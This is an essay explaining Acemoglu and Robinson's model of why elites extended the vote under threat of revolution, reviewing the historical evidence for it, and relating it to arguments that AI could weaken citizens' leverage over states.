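# Votes granted under threat of revolution, and what happens when AI weakens workers' leverage

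## Why elites gave the poor the vote: the Acemoglu and Robinson model

In the early nineteenth century, only a propertied minority could vote in most of Western Europe. Over the next hundred years or so, governments drawn largely from that minority extended the franchise, or right to vote, to men with less property, then to men with none, and eventually to women. Britain began in 1832, while France, Germany and Sweden took different routes. Taxes and social spending rose in the decades that followed. Historians and political scientists have long asked why the rich agreed to this. One answer is that they wanted to prevent revolution. That answer now also matters to people who study artificial intelligence. If ordinary people got the vote because they could put pressure on the powerful, a technology that weakens that pressure might weaken the vote too.

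It is puzzling that elites gave the poor the vote. When everyone votes and the majority decides, the outcome depends on the median voter, the person in the middle of the income ranking. Where most people are poor, the median voter is poor and gains from taxing the rich. An elite that foresees this should keep the vote to itself. If it fears unrest, it could hand out money and stay in power, which seems cheaper than sharing the vote.

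In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that promising the poor redistribution without giving them the vote often fails because the poor have no reason to believe the promise. They put the argument into a small mathematical model, and much of the later literature starts from it. The two economists shared the 2024 economics prize with Simon Johnson, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) described Acemoglu and Robinson's approach as the standard framework for studying how political and economic development interact.

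### The commitment problem

Suppose crowds fill the capital and the government doubts its soldiers' loyalty. The elite offers to tax itself and give the proceeds to the poor, this year and every year. The poor can count on this year's money, but both sides know that once the crowds go home, the elite will be able to stop paying and will have a motive to do so. The poor therefore value the offer at what it will bring in while the threat lasts, which may be less than they could get by revolting. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise isn't credible because whoever makes it will later be able to break it and will want to.

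Extending the franchise solves the problem by handing over the decision itself. Once the poor are a majority of voters, they set next year's tax and need not trust anyone. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) describes the exchange using two of Acemoglu and Robinson's terms. De facto power comes from what people can do, such as revolt, while de jure power comes from law and is, in this case, the right to choose how much to redistribute in future. When the poor threaten revolt, they have temporary de facto power, and they use it to obtain de jure power, which lasts. The elite would rather pay now and keep de jure power, so it extends the vote only when payment alone will not prevent a revolt.

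### How the model works

A society contains two groups, the poor and a rich elite. The poor make up a share λ of the population, where λ is more than half. Each poor person owns capital hᵖ, and each rich person owns a larger amount, hʳ. Capital combines skills, machines and land. The average holding is H.

People can put their capital to work in the market, where each unit produces A, or at home, where it produces a smaller amount B. The government can tax only market output, and everyone pays the same rate and receives the same transfer. At a tax rate τ, an owner keeps (1 − τ)A per unit in the market, compared with B at home. Once τ rises above (A − B)/A, everybody moves their capital home and revenue falls to zero, so no government, elite or democratic, wants to exceed that rate.

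The poor can also revolt. A revolt always succeeds and gives them the economy's capital, but the fighting destroys part of it. If a share μ survives, each poor person receives μAH/λ in every later period and the rich receive nothing. The model depends on μ changing over time. In each period, μ is high with probability q and zero otherwise, regardless of its value in the previous period, so q measures how often the elite faces a real threat.

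Each period begins with everyone learning whether μ is high or zero. The elite then either permanently extends the franchise or keeps power and sets a tax rate. The poor see this choice and decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, the median voter, who is poor, sets the tax rate. Finally, people use their capital for production and collect their incomes. They value a payoff one period later at a fraction β of the same payoff today.

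In quiet periods a revolt would gain the poor nothing, so the elite pays nothing. In threatening periods it faces the revolution constraint: the poor revolt if that is worth more to them, over their whole future, than what the elite offers. Acemoglu and Robinson make two assumptions that confine attention to the cases where the franchise matters. Assumption 1 is that a single payment, even at the highest feasible tax, will not buy off a revolt:

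μAH / [λ(1 − β)] > Ahᵖ / (1 − β) + (A − B)(H − hᵖ)

Dividing by (1 − β) turns a steady income into its lifetime value, and the last term is the one-off gain from the transfer. Assumption 2 is that democracy is good enough to prevent a revolt, because it gives a poor person more per period than revolution would:

Bhᵖ + (A − B)H > μAH / λ

The most the elite can credibly offer without giving up power lies between those extremes. It can pay the maximum transfer in every threatening period and nothing in the quiet ones, which is temporary redistribution. To a poor person in a threatening period, that is worth

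V(q) = [Bhᵖ + (A − B)H − β(1 − q)(A − B)(H − hᵖ)] / (1 − β)

This is the paper's equation (3). The first two terms in the bracket are a poor person's income in a democracy, and the subtracted term accounts for the missing transfers in quiet periods. As q rises, fewer periods are quiet and V(q) goes up. It rises from the value of a single payment at q = 0, which is worse than revolt by Assumption 1, to the value of democracy at q = 1, which is better than revolt by Assumption 2. At a threshold q* between 0 and 1, temporary redistribution is worth exactly as much as revolt.

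Proposition 1, the paper's main result, follows from that. If q is below q*, the elite extends the franchise the first time a threat appears. If q is above q*, the elite keeps power and redistributes money to the poor, at a tax rate just high enough to prevent revolution. No revolution takes place in either case.

### A worked example

Suppose the poor are 80 percent of the population. Each poor person has 1 unit of capital and each rich person has 11, so the average is 3. Let A = 1, B = 0.7 and β = 0.9, and let μ = 0.4 in threatening periods. The tax ceiling is then 30 percent, and incomes per period are as follows.

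| | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule, no transfers | 1 | 11 |
| Elite rule, maximum transfers | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| Democracy | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| After a revolt | 1.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.9, a steady income is worth ten times its yearly amount, so revolt is worth 15 to a poor person and democracy 16. Receiving the maximum transfer once, with no transfers afterward, is worth 10.6. Both assumptions hold because democracy is worth more than revolt and a single transfer is worth less.

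For temporary redistribution, equation (3) reduces to 16 − 5.4(1 − q). When the threat is present half the time (q = 0.5), this equals 13.3. The elite would prefer this deal to democracy, because it would pay the tax in only half the periods instead of all of them, but the poor would reject it and revolt. The offer reaches 15 when q is about 0.815, which is q*. At q = 0.9, a tax of about 27 percent in threatening periods is enough, rather than the full 30 percent.

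### Why a frequent threat makes the vote less likely

In the model, the best-organised workers are the least likely to win the vote, contrary to what one would expect. Workers who can threaten revolution nine years in ten believe the elite's promises because they know it will have to pay them again next year. If workers get only one such chance in a generation, they cannot rely on future payments, so only a permanent change like the vote will satisfy them.

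Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain an otherwise puzzling contrast. Late nineteenth-century Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement, but its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, responded by creating a welfare state and left the elite in control. Britain and France, where labour was weaker, extended the franchise. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret Germany as a country with a high q.

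This example may be too neat. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a recent paper that builds on the same logic, points out that Bismarck introduced social insurance while banning the socialist party he was trying to outbid. If the ban had worked, the threat would have become rarer, and according to the model that should have made the insurance less believable. *Crisis without Collapse* also treats the welfare state as a commitment device in its own right, alongside the franchise. Acemoglu and Robinson come close to this in their conclusion, where they observe that governments seem to find social security harder to cut than other transfers and wonder whether the founders of such programmes intended this. If so, German workers may have trusted their pensions more because pensions are hard to abolish than because of how often unrest occurred.

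Inequality has a more expected effect. When the rich are richer, revolt is more tempting because there is more to seize. Temporary redistribution also becomes more valuable, but more slowly, so q* rises and the elite has to extend the franchise in more cases. In the example q* is 0.71 when each rich person has 10 units of capital, 0.81 at 11 and 0.90 at 12. (In a later passage of the paper the threshold falls as inequality grows, which contradicts both the paper's own derivation and these numbers.) Below 6 units the poor would not revolt even if they received nothing, and a society that equal might never democratise. Above 13.5 units even the vote cannot prevent a revolution, because the tax ceiling stops democracy from giving the poor as much as seizure would. A higher B has a similar effect because it makes capital easier to hide from the tax collector, so temporary redistribution and democracy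 both give the poor less. In the example the vote no longer prevents revolution once B passes 0.75.

In the second half of the paper, people can invest, but only at a fixed cost that the poor cannot afford. The rich accumulate wealth and inequality rises until the threat of revolution forces them to extend the franchise. The transfers that follow let the poor invest too, and inequality falls. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this explains the Kuznets curve, the rise and later fall of inequality that the economist Simon Kuznets observed in industrialising countries. If an early round of temporary redistribution is enough to get the poor investing, however, inequality stops growing, and the elite can meet every later threat without giving up power. They suggest South Korea and Taiwan as examples, since governments there redistributed land in response to the threat of communism, and democracy came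 much later.

### The correction

Proposition 1 was wrong as originally stated, and Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) returned to it eighteen years later in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. The worked example is enough to show where the gap is.

The threshold q* comes from comparing revolt with a future in which the elite only ever makes temporary transfers. Below q*, however, the elite is supposed to extend the franchise whenever a threat appears. Suppose the poor expect this, but the elite answers today's threat with the maximum transfer and no vote. A poor person who accepts gets 1.6 now and expects democracy, worth 16, at the next threat. At q = 0.5 the wait is short, so accepting is worth about 15.5, while revolt is worth 15. The poor therefore accept, and an elite that knows this has no reason to extend the franchise today. It will have no reason at the next threat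 either, so the poor can't expect democracy then, and that expectation was why they accepted.

Waiting is worthwhile whenever q is above about 0.306. Extension is therefore certain only below that figure, and temporary redistribution is stable only above 0.815. Between the two figures there is an equilibrium in which both sides randomise, but none in which both act predictably. At each threat the elite extends the franchise with some probability and otherwise offers the maximum transfer, and the poor occasionally reject the transfer and revolt. At q = 0.5 the chance of extension is 0.38, and the poor revolt against roughly one offer in 45. A more frequent threat still makes the vote less likely, but the chance of extension falls gradually from one to zero across this range instead of dropping at a single threshold.

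The trouble comes from treating democracy as all or nothing. The full vote is worth 16 to the poor when 15 would keep the peace, and that surplus is what makes it worth waiting for. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2020), in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice*, a comment on the correction, treat democratisation as a matter of degree. Their 2017 article already contained a model of this kind, in which the elite chooses ρ, the probability that the majority and not the elite will set policy in any period. The smallest ρ that prevents revolt is

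ρ = [δ(1 − q) − κ] / [δ(1 − q)]

where δ is the discount factor and κ the cost of revolt in a threatening period. With δ = 0.9 and κ = 0.3, the majority gets 63 percent of the say when q is 0.1, a third when q is 0.5, and none once q passes two-thirds. Partial concessions also repair the original example. If the elite can grant a diluted vote worth exactly 15, the poor gain nothing by waiting for it, and the range in which extension is certain stretches back up to 0.815.

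Dower and colleagues tested the prediction on the local assemblies that Tsar Alexander II created in 1864. They found that peasants received fewer seats in districts with a history of frequent unrest, as the model implies. But later spending on rural schools did not follow the pattern we would expect if the seats had served as a commitment to redistribute, so the prediction may hold for some other reason.

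All of this assumes that people respond only to the present situation. An appendix to the 2000 paper lets them respond to past behavior too. The poor can then refuse any settlement short of the vote if the elite stopped paying during the last quiet spell. Fearing this, the elite keep paying something in quiet periods. That eases the commitment problem, so the elite can keep power over a wider range of q, down to about 0.44 in the example.

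### What the model assumes

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson admit to using "Occam's razor rather brutally and heroically". Their 2000 model is even simpler, and several of its simplifications affect how far it can be extended.

The model's most important assumption is that nobody can take the vote back. If the elite could cancel the franchise as soon as μ fell to zero, the vote would be worth no more than a promise of cash. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by arguing that shutting people out again is hard once political parties exist, and they deal with coups in separate work.

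In the model, a revolt always succeeds. The poor act together because anyone who doesn't join can be denied a share of the spoils. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that each person might still hold back for fear that others will, but they set this problem aside.

In the model, the elite has no army, so it can pay the poor or extend the franchise but cannot use force. Acemoglu and Robinson considered repression separately in *Democratization or Repression*, where they argued that small concessions can look like weakness and invite larger demands, leaving the elite to choose between repression and full democracy. If they are right, the partial concessions that repair Proposition 1 may not always be available.

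Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, raise the different objection that the poor cannot make binding promises either. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a democratic majority must tax everyone at one rate and stop at the ceiling, so each rich person in the example keeps 8.6 out of 11. A real majority could single out the old elite for special taxes, confiscation or prosecution, and keep going until the elite was about to attempt a coup. An elite that expected this would rather fight. In the cases Fearon and Francois focus on, the elite allows democracy only if it keeps direct control of some sources of income afterward.

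Work hardly appears in the model. Output depends on capital alone, and each person's income before tax depends only on what that person owns. If every poor person in the example went on strike in a quiet period, each rich person would still earn 11. The poor have leverage because they can seize capital. Only the owners of capital can do damage by refusing to take part. They can pull their capital out of the market when taxes get too high, and that ability keeps the tax rate at 30 percent.

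## Whether fear of revolution explains the historical extensions of the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson built their model with Britain, France, Germany and Sweden in mind. They argue that the threat of revolution was the main reason the elite in each country extended the vote to poorer people. Other researchers have since tested that claim against parliamentary records, riot data and two centuries of regime change. They found good support for the idea that unrest made reform more likely, but much less for the idea that elites extended the vote to make a promise of redistribution believable, a motive the model depends on.

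### The case from four countries

The most detailed evidence comes from Britain. The Reform Act of 1832 followed two decades of disorder, from the Luddite riots of 1811–16 to the Swing riots, a rising of farm labourers that began in 1830. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need and turned him down. A sharp economic slump followed, and in July 1866 there were riots in Hyde Park. The next year Parliament passed an act that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and in 1884 it passed another that doubled it.

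In Sweden, Conservatives defeated a proposal for full male suffrage in 1917 but dropped their opposition in 1918, after revolution in Russia and upheaval in Germany had made protests at home look more dangerous. In Germany, men over 25 had been able to vote since the 1870s, but parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled the rural vote. German voters began to decide who governed only in 1919, after the army's collapse had brought the country close to revolution.

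France fits the model less well. In the model, the elite avoids revolution by extending the vote. In 1848 King Louis-Philippe refused even a small extension and lost his throne, and the new republic gave all men the vote. Two years later the legislature took it away from 2.8 million of them, which the model assumes cannot happen. Universal male suffrage came back in earnest after France lost a war with Prussia in 1870 and Parisians rose in the Commune.

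The pressure on the elite also took different forms. Swedish workers withheld their work in a demonstration strike before the reform of 1909. Acemoglu and Robinson treat strikes, riots and armed risings alike as signs that revolution was possible, so we cannot tell from their cases which kind of leverage mattered.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations. One is that Enlightenment ideas persuaded elites that excluding the poor was unjust. They reply that Europeans were reading Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Swedish and German elites resisted extending the vote long after British and French elites had given in. They accept that changing values largely explain votes for women in Britain, which posed less risk of redistribution to the rich. Another explanation is that the middle class wanted workers as allies in order to tax the rich, but Acemoglu and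 Robinson find few middle-class politicians who wanted this. In 1848, French republicans reluctantly gave workers the vote under pressure from crowds in the streets of Paris.

Party competition is harder to dismiss. In 1866 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped defeat a Liberal reform bill, and in 1867, now in office, Disraeli passed a more radical one, which looks like an attempt to win new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act was a poor way to do so, because it enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the counties, where Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the next election. *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck's early draft of a study of the 1832 act, cites two findings that weaken this reply. Berlinski and Dewan found that the 1867 reform did not cause the Liberals' later rise, so the Conservatives'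 defeat is weak evidence of Disraeli's aims. Turner and Zhan found that the London stock market reacted badly to the bill, though investors should have welcomed it if they thought it would prevent a revolution.

### What Earl Grey meant by "revolution"

The best-known evidence is a remark by Earl Grey, the prime minister whose government passed the 1832 Reform Act. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, when Grey introduced the reform in 1831, he told Parliament that nobody opposed universal suffrage more firmly than he did, and that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

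Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, traced the words to two separate statements. The remark about universal suffrage appears in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a pro-reform newspaper, in November 1831, with no indication of where Grey made it. The rest comes from Grey's first speech as prime minister, in the House of Lords in November 1830, months before there was a bill. Russell introduced all three versions of the bill, in the Commons. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, repeat the error that Grey introduced the bill to the Commons with these words, and the Aidt and Franck draft wrongly places them in a Commons debate of March 1831.

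Osborne argues that "revolution" here did not mean an uprising either, but a wholesale change to the electoral system, such as universal suffrage. This fits what Grey had just told the Lords, that people who would reject moderate reform "expect revolution and not reform". On this reading, Grey wanted a moderate reform in order to prevent a much larger one. The context supports this reading better, though Grey did say elsewhere in the speech that the country's "welfare and safety" depended on public confidence in Parliament, so he may also have had an uprising in mind.

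Whatever Grey meant, the act does not fit the 2000 model well. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note that in their model, extending the vote has no value as a commitment if the poor remain short of a majority. A contributor to the same issue of the *Poor Man's Guardian* explained the act differently, comparing it to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each, pays the five strongest and most influential in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book allows for something similar. When the poor cannot revolt without middle-class leaders, giving the middle class the vote may be enough to prevent a revolt.

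### Riots, revolutions and the timing of reform

The threat of revolution is hard to measure because a successful threat wins reform without a revolution. Aidt and Jensen therefore counted revolutions abroad, reasoning that news of a revolution in Paris would encourage radicals in Copenhagen and frighten the Danish king. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main analysis on the 16 largest. In 12 Western European countries, one more of these large events elsewhere was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform that year. Because reforms were rare, the increase in odds was small in absolute terms. For example, odds of 1 to 20 would become 1.75 to 20. Nearby revolutions had more effect than distant ones. Leaving out the years after 1913, when war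 and revolution are hard to tell apart, barely changed the estimated rise in the share of voters.

Aidt and Jensen found that foreign revolutions did less to widen the vote where inequality was higher, whereas the 2000 model predicts that inequality pushes elites toward extending it. Their explanation is that a very rich elite has more to fear from democracy and looks for alternatives such as repression, which the 2000 model leaves out. Their version of the theory leaves out cash transfers, so they cannot tell from their test whether an elite extended the vote because nobody would believe its promises or simply because it was frightened.

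*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck 2015), the published version of the earlier draft, examines a single reform. The Swing riots peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Each extra riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform. The same riots had no relation to the 1830 results, which suggests that they did not just break out in places that were already turning Whig. Between the two elections the reformers' average share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of that rise to the riots, although the averages they give imply 5.2 points out of 13.7, which is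 closer to two-fifths. Their other methods produce effects two to five times as large.

Voters who had seen violence close up backed reform, so fear of disorder did move people who had the vote. But the rioters were farm labourers, who gained no vote in 1832, and the Whig government put their rising down by force. In the draft, Aidt and Franck also examine the Commons vote of March 1831, when the bill passed by 302 to 301. They found that the riots had no direct influence on how MPs voted, while peaceful meetings, demonstrations and petitions did.

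Wider samples also link unrest to reform. The political scientist Adam Przeworski (2009) studied 348 extensions of the vote and found them more frequent after political unrest. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that Aidt and Gabriel Leon found a similar link between riots and democratic change in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007.

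Many theories predict that unrest makes reform more likely. The Russian study by Dower and colleagues is more telling because it tests a prediction distinctive to Acemoglu and Robinson, that frequent unrest makes reform less likely. Using a count of disturbances from 1851 to 1863, the study found that restive districts got fewer peasant seats. Records of unrest are patchy, and restive districts may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also estimated the effect of unrest using two of its older sources, the extent of serfdom and the mix of religions. The results were similar with both.

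The schooling evidence against the commitment theory comes from districts that had no assembly. Peasants there could rely only on threats, so if the theory were right, unrest should have improved rural schools more than it did elsewhere, but it improved them less. The emancipation of the serfs in 1861, on terms that disappointed them, had also increased unrest instead of calming it. Where there were assemblies, peasants usually held a minority of the seats and could not set policy alone. Officials may simply have kept seats from peasants they considered dangerous, which would produce the same pattern without any promise of redistribution.

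### Rulers who made mistakes

Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, doubts that most rulers who brought in democracy meant to. He collected 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015, of which 270 involved an identifiable reform. For each he wrote a short history and judged how well it matched five theories in which rulers choose democracy deliberately. Depending on the definition of democratisation, at least one of the five theories probably fits 22 to 39 percent of episodes, while rulers' mistakes probably contributed to 67 to 85 percent. The two groups overlap because a ruler can make a mistake first and bargain afterward. Of the five, Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fits 4 to 6 percent of episodes. Its clearest case is South Africa in 1994, and the probable ones include Belgium in 1848, Britain in 1884 and Sweden in 1917–19.

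David Art reached a similar result for the West in an unpublished 2012 paper, which Treisman summarises. Art examined 16 democratisations from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and found significant evidence that fear of revolution prompted reform in two, and ambiguous evidence in another three.

Yet Treisman also found popular unrest before 75 to 84 percent of democratisations. The commitment theory, though, requires much more. The protesters must want redistribution, the rulers must respond by bringing the poor into politics, redistribution must follow, the protests must subside, and the rich must not take everything back soon afterward. Many episodes do not meet all these conditions. Crowds may be angry about a stolen election or a lost war. They may throw the ruler out, as Parisians did in 1848, and leave others to extend the vote. Some rulers have shared power to redistribute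 less. Poland's communists, for example, hoped that bringing in Solidarity, the opposition trade union, would win support for painful price reforms.

Treisman's method does favor mistakes over deliberate choice as an explanation. A theory of deliberate choice has to match the record on several points at once, while the mistake explanation counts if any one of ten kinds of mistake contributed. Hindsight also makes it easy to see what a fallen ruler should have done. Treisman's sample also extends far beyond the period Acemoglu and Robinson wrote about. Theories of deliberate choice do better before 1927, but even then no single theory explains more than a fifth of cases.

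The threat of revolution can also be what makes a ruler's decision a mistake. Adolphe Thiers, Louis-Philippe's last prime minister, begged the king to add fifty or a hundred thousand voters, but the king refused for fear of losing his majority. The refusal was a fatal error only because Parisians were ready to revolt. Treisman's findings are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that elites calculated carefully than against the claim that popular pressure brought the vote.

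### Votes for public goods and votes for soldiers

Two of the theories that Treisman examined explain extensions of the vote by something other than the threat of revolt. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that part of the elite wants a larger electorate for its own benefit. Politicians can win support with favours to particular people or with public goods, such as clean water, which everyone can use at once. Suppose a politician can either hand out £1,000 to voters or spend it on a drain worth £2 to every resident. With 100 voters, the handout comes to £10 each and wins more support than the drain. With 10,000 voters, it comes to only 10 pence each, so the politician does better by building the drain. Members of the elite who prefer drains to patronage can therefore gain by giving poorer people the vote, even if nobody threatens them.

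Treisman found that this explanation fits only 1 or 2 percent of episodes, possibly including early nineteenth-century Britain, and Przeworski found little or no statistical support for it. If it were the usual reason for extending the vote, it would matter little whether the poor had any leverage. One of the few clear examples did not last. The Ottoman reformer Midhat Pasha argued in 1875 that a national assembly would curb the palace's corruption and waste. A new sultan granted a constitution in 1876, then banished Midhat, dissolved parliament and suspended the constitution the following year.

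According to the other theory, ordinary men's leverage came from military service, because a state that needs them to fight has to give them a reason. The sociologist Max Weber argued that European elites had to give the masses political power along with weapons. Historians often cite Italy, where Giovanni Giolitti's government extended the vote in 1912 while conscripts were fighting in Libya. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war was associated with a rise of 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but had no clear effect on when countries passed reforms.

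Treisman found that 23 to 45 percent of democratisations happened around the time of a war, a civil war or a serious threat of one, but he found evidence that rulers granted rights to motivate or reward fighters in only about 5 percent. More often, a lost war discredited the government, as the Falklands War did in Argentina, or allowed the victors to impose new institutions, as the United States did in Japan. Still, soldiers who did win the vote by fighting won it because the state needed large numbers of them, so a state that could fight without them would have less reason to offer it.

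### Whether redistribution followed

If the vote was a promise of redistribution, redistribution should have followed. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927. The state committed itself to schooling for all children in 1870, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent that year to 100 percent in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite figures showing no redistribution in Sweden before 1920 and a sharp increase afterward. Other reforms fit this timing less well. British pensions and unemployment insurance arrived between 1906 and 1914, about forty years after the act of 1867. In France, strikes became legal and primary schooling spread in the 1860s, under Louis Napoleon's empire and before the Third Republic.

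Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of the Kuznets curve also requires inequality to have fallen once the poor could vote. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For England and Wales they give 0.400 in 1823, 0.627 in 1871 and 0.443 in 1901, so inequality peaked soon after the 1867 act and then fell steeply.

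These figures are weak evidence. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that nineteenth-century data are not very reliable and that Charles Feinstein, an economic historian, disputed this account of British inequality in 1988. They also introduce the figures as income inequality but later describe them as inequality of earnings. If the figures cover only earnings, they leave out rents and profits, and taxing the rich to pay the poor would not directly change them. Schooling could change them by making more workers skilled, but the coefficient had already fallen to 0.55 by 1881, when few workers had been through the new schools. Inequality peaked around 1900 in Germany and just before the First World War in Sweden, in both cases before the reforms of 1918–19.

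Acemoglu and Robinson later worked with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo on *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), which compares countries before and after they became democracies. They found that democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income, but they found no robust effect on inequality. Their possible reasons include that the rich may gain control of a democracy and that elected governments may serve the middle class more than the poor.

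## The argument that states treat citizens well because they need their work

In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites gave up power because of what the poor might do in a crisis. Most people who write about AI and democracy start from ordinary times instead. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and these writers think that this need, more than fear, has made governments treat people well. The argument has four steps:

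1. States and firms depend on large numbers of people for work, taxes and military service.
2. That dependence gave them a reason to provide schools, legal rights and votes.
3. AI could do the work, generate the taxable income and eventually do much of the fighting.
4. States and firms would then lose their reason to provide these things.

Few people dispute that states have needed their populations. It is much less certain that this need led them to provide schools and grant the vote, and the claim that AI will end that need is a forecast.

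### Voting and dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to people gradually losing influence over economies, cultures and states as AI takes over what they used to do, even if no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep a state working in their interest. The explicit way is voting, because a government that ignores voters can lose office. The implicit way is through the state's dependence on their cooperation. People run the government's offices, make up its police and army, and mostly pay their taxes willingly, so a government that treats them badly enough stops functioning. The researchers suspect that this implicit control matters more, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

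Kulveit and colleagues draw their history from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that war shaped European government. Rulers needed men and money to fight, and when the people who had them resisted, rulers often granted rights, courts or assemblies in return. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to the industrial age, when states needed educated workers to compete and willing soldiers to fight, and so had reason to offer schooling and political rights.

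AI could undo this. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, the government can tax the companies that own them and gains little from having productive citizens. If machines take over police and military work, fewer people can refuse an order. Elections might continue, but the state, Kulveit and colleagues write, "would face a lower cost to sliding back citizen power". It would need to make fewer concessions and could cut civil liberties with fewer consequences for itself. Supporting people out of AI profits would not solve this and might make it worse, because people would depend on government payments and the government would no longer need their taxes.

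A state that doesn't need its citizens' work may lose less by treating them badly, but that alone doesn't give it a reason to do so. A government that has to win elections needs votes, including those of people who pay no tax. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly neither work nor fight, yet politicians court them because they vote. So people can lose their economic value and keep their influence, at least while elections decide who governs. But the governments of these countries still need almost everyone else, so the example doesn't show how long elections would last if a government needed hardly anyone.

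The powerful have also depended on people's work while treating them badly. Tilly's own account includes Russia, where the tsars needed soldiers and taxes as badly as any ruler in Europe and got them by binding peasants more tightly to their landlords. Slave owners depended entirely on the work of the people they enslaved. The powerful can use force to get the work they need, and they are likely to offer rights only if people can withhold something, for instance by striking, leaving or hiding their money.

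Some of the evidence that states depend on their citizens' work may instead be evidence that they fear revolt. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2022) on schooling, but she argues that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schools after civil wars to teach obedience. Kulveit and colleagues also attribute the later democratization of South Korea and Taiwan partly to the state's need for an educated population, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson stress the threat of communism there.

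### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by analogy with oil. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening the regime. AI that could do any job would remove the financial reason. States and companies would then lose their incentive to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse".

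One objection is that we will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but a government that no longer profits from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools. They expect people's political influence to shrink too, because people without incomes struggle to make demands. A government that taxed its AI companies to support everyone else might also fall behind rival states that didn't.

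Drago and Laine compare this future to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its people's work. Such countries often suffer from a "resource curse", in which natural wealth accompanies slow growth, poverty and bad government. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply shares like those, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. They expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop other industries, and because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

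Neither of these works bases its argument on the model of the franchise. Kulveit and colleagues build on Tilly and on research into rentier states. Drago and Laine cite Acemoglu and Robinson's work with Simon Johnson, but as evidence for the resource curse.

Von Knebel (2026) comes closest to using the model in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He cites Acemoglu and Robinson on Britain, France, Sweden and Germany and repeats the Earl Grey quotation that Osborne has since criticized in detail. But he concludes that fear of being overthrown was probably not the main force behind modern democracy. He puts more weight on growth that made societies more equal, rulers' need for mass armies and employers' need for educated workers.

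Von Knebel's evidence against the fear explanation is weak. He points out that countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic, and that well-armed Libyans still needed NATO's help to remove Muammar al-Qaddafi. But the model depends on whether the poor can act together and seize the economy's capital, which is not the same as owning guns, and Treisman found popular unrest before most democratisations. Von Knebel is more persuasive when he describes a weakness in the explanation he prefers. Schooling takes decades to produce results and benefits all employers a little, so no single factory owner had much reason to press for it.

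### What oil did to democracy

The comparison with oil works only if oil money makes countries less democratic, and does so because rulers stop needing taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters were less democratic than other countries at similar income levels. But oil may not be the cause, because a dictator who stifles every other industry will end up dependent on oil even if oil had nothing to do with creating the dictatorship.

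In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that they became more democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect profits that foreign companies had been taking.

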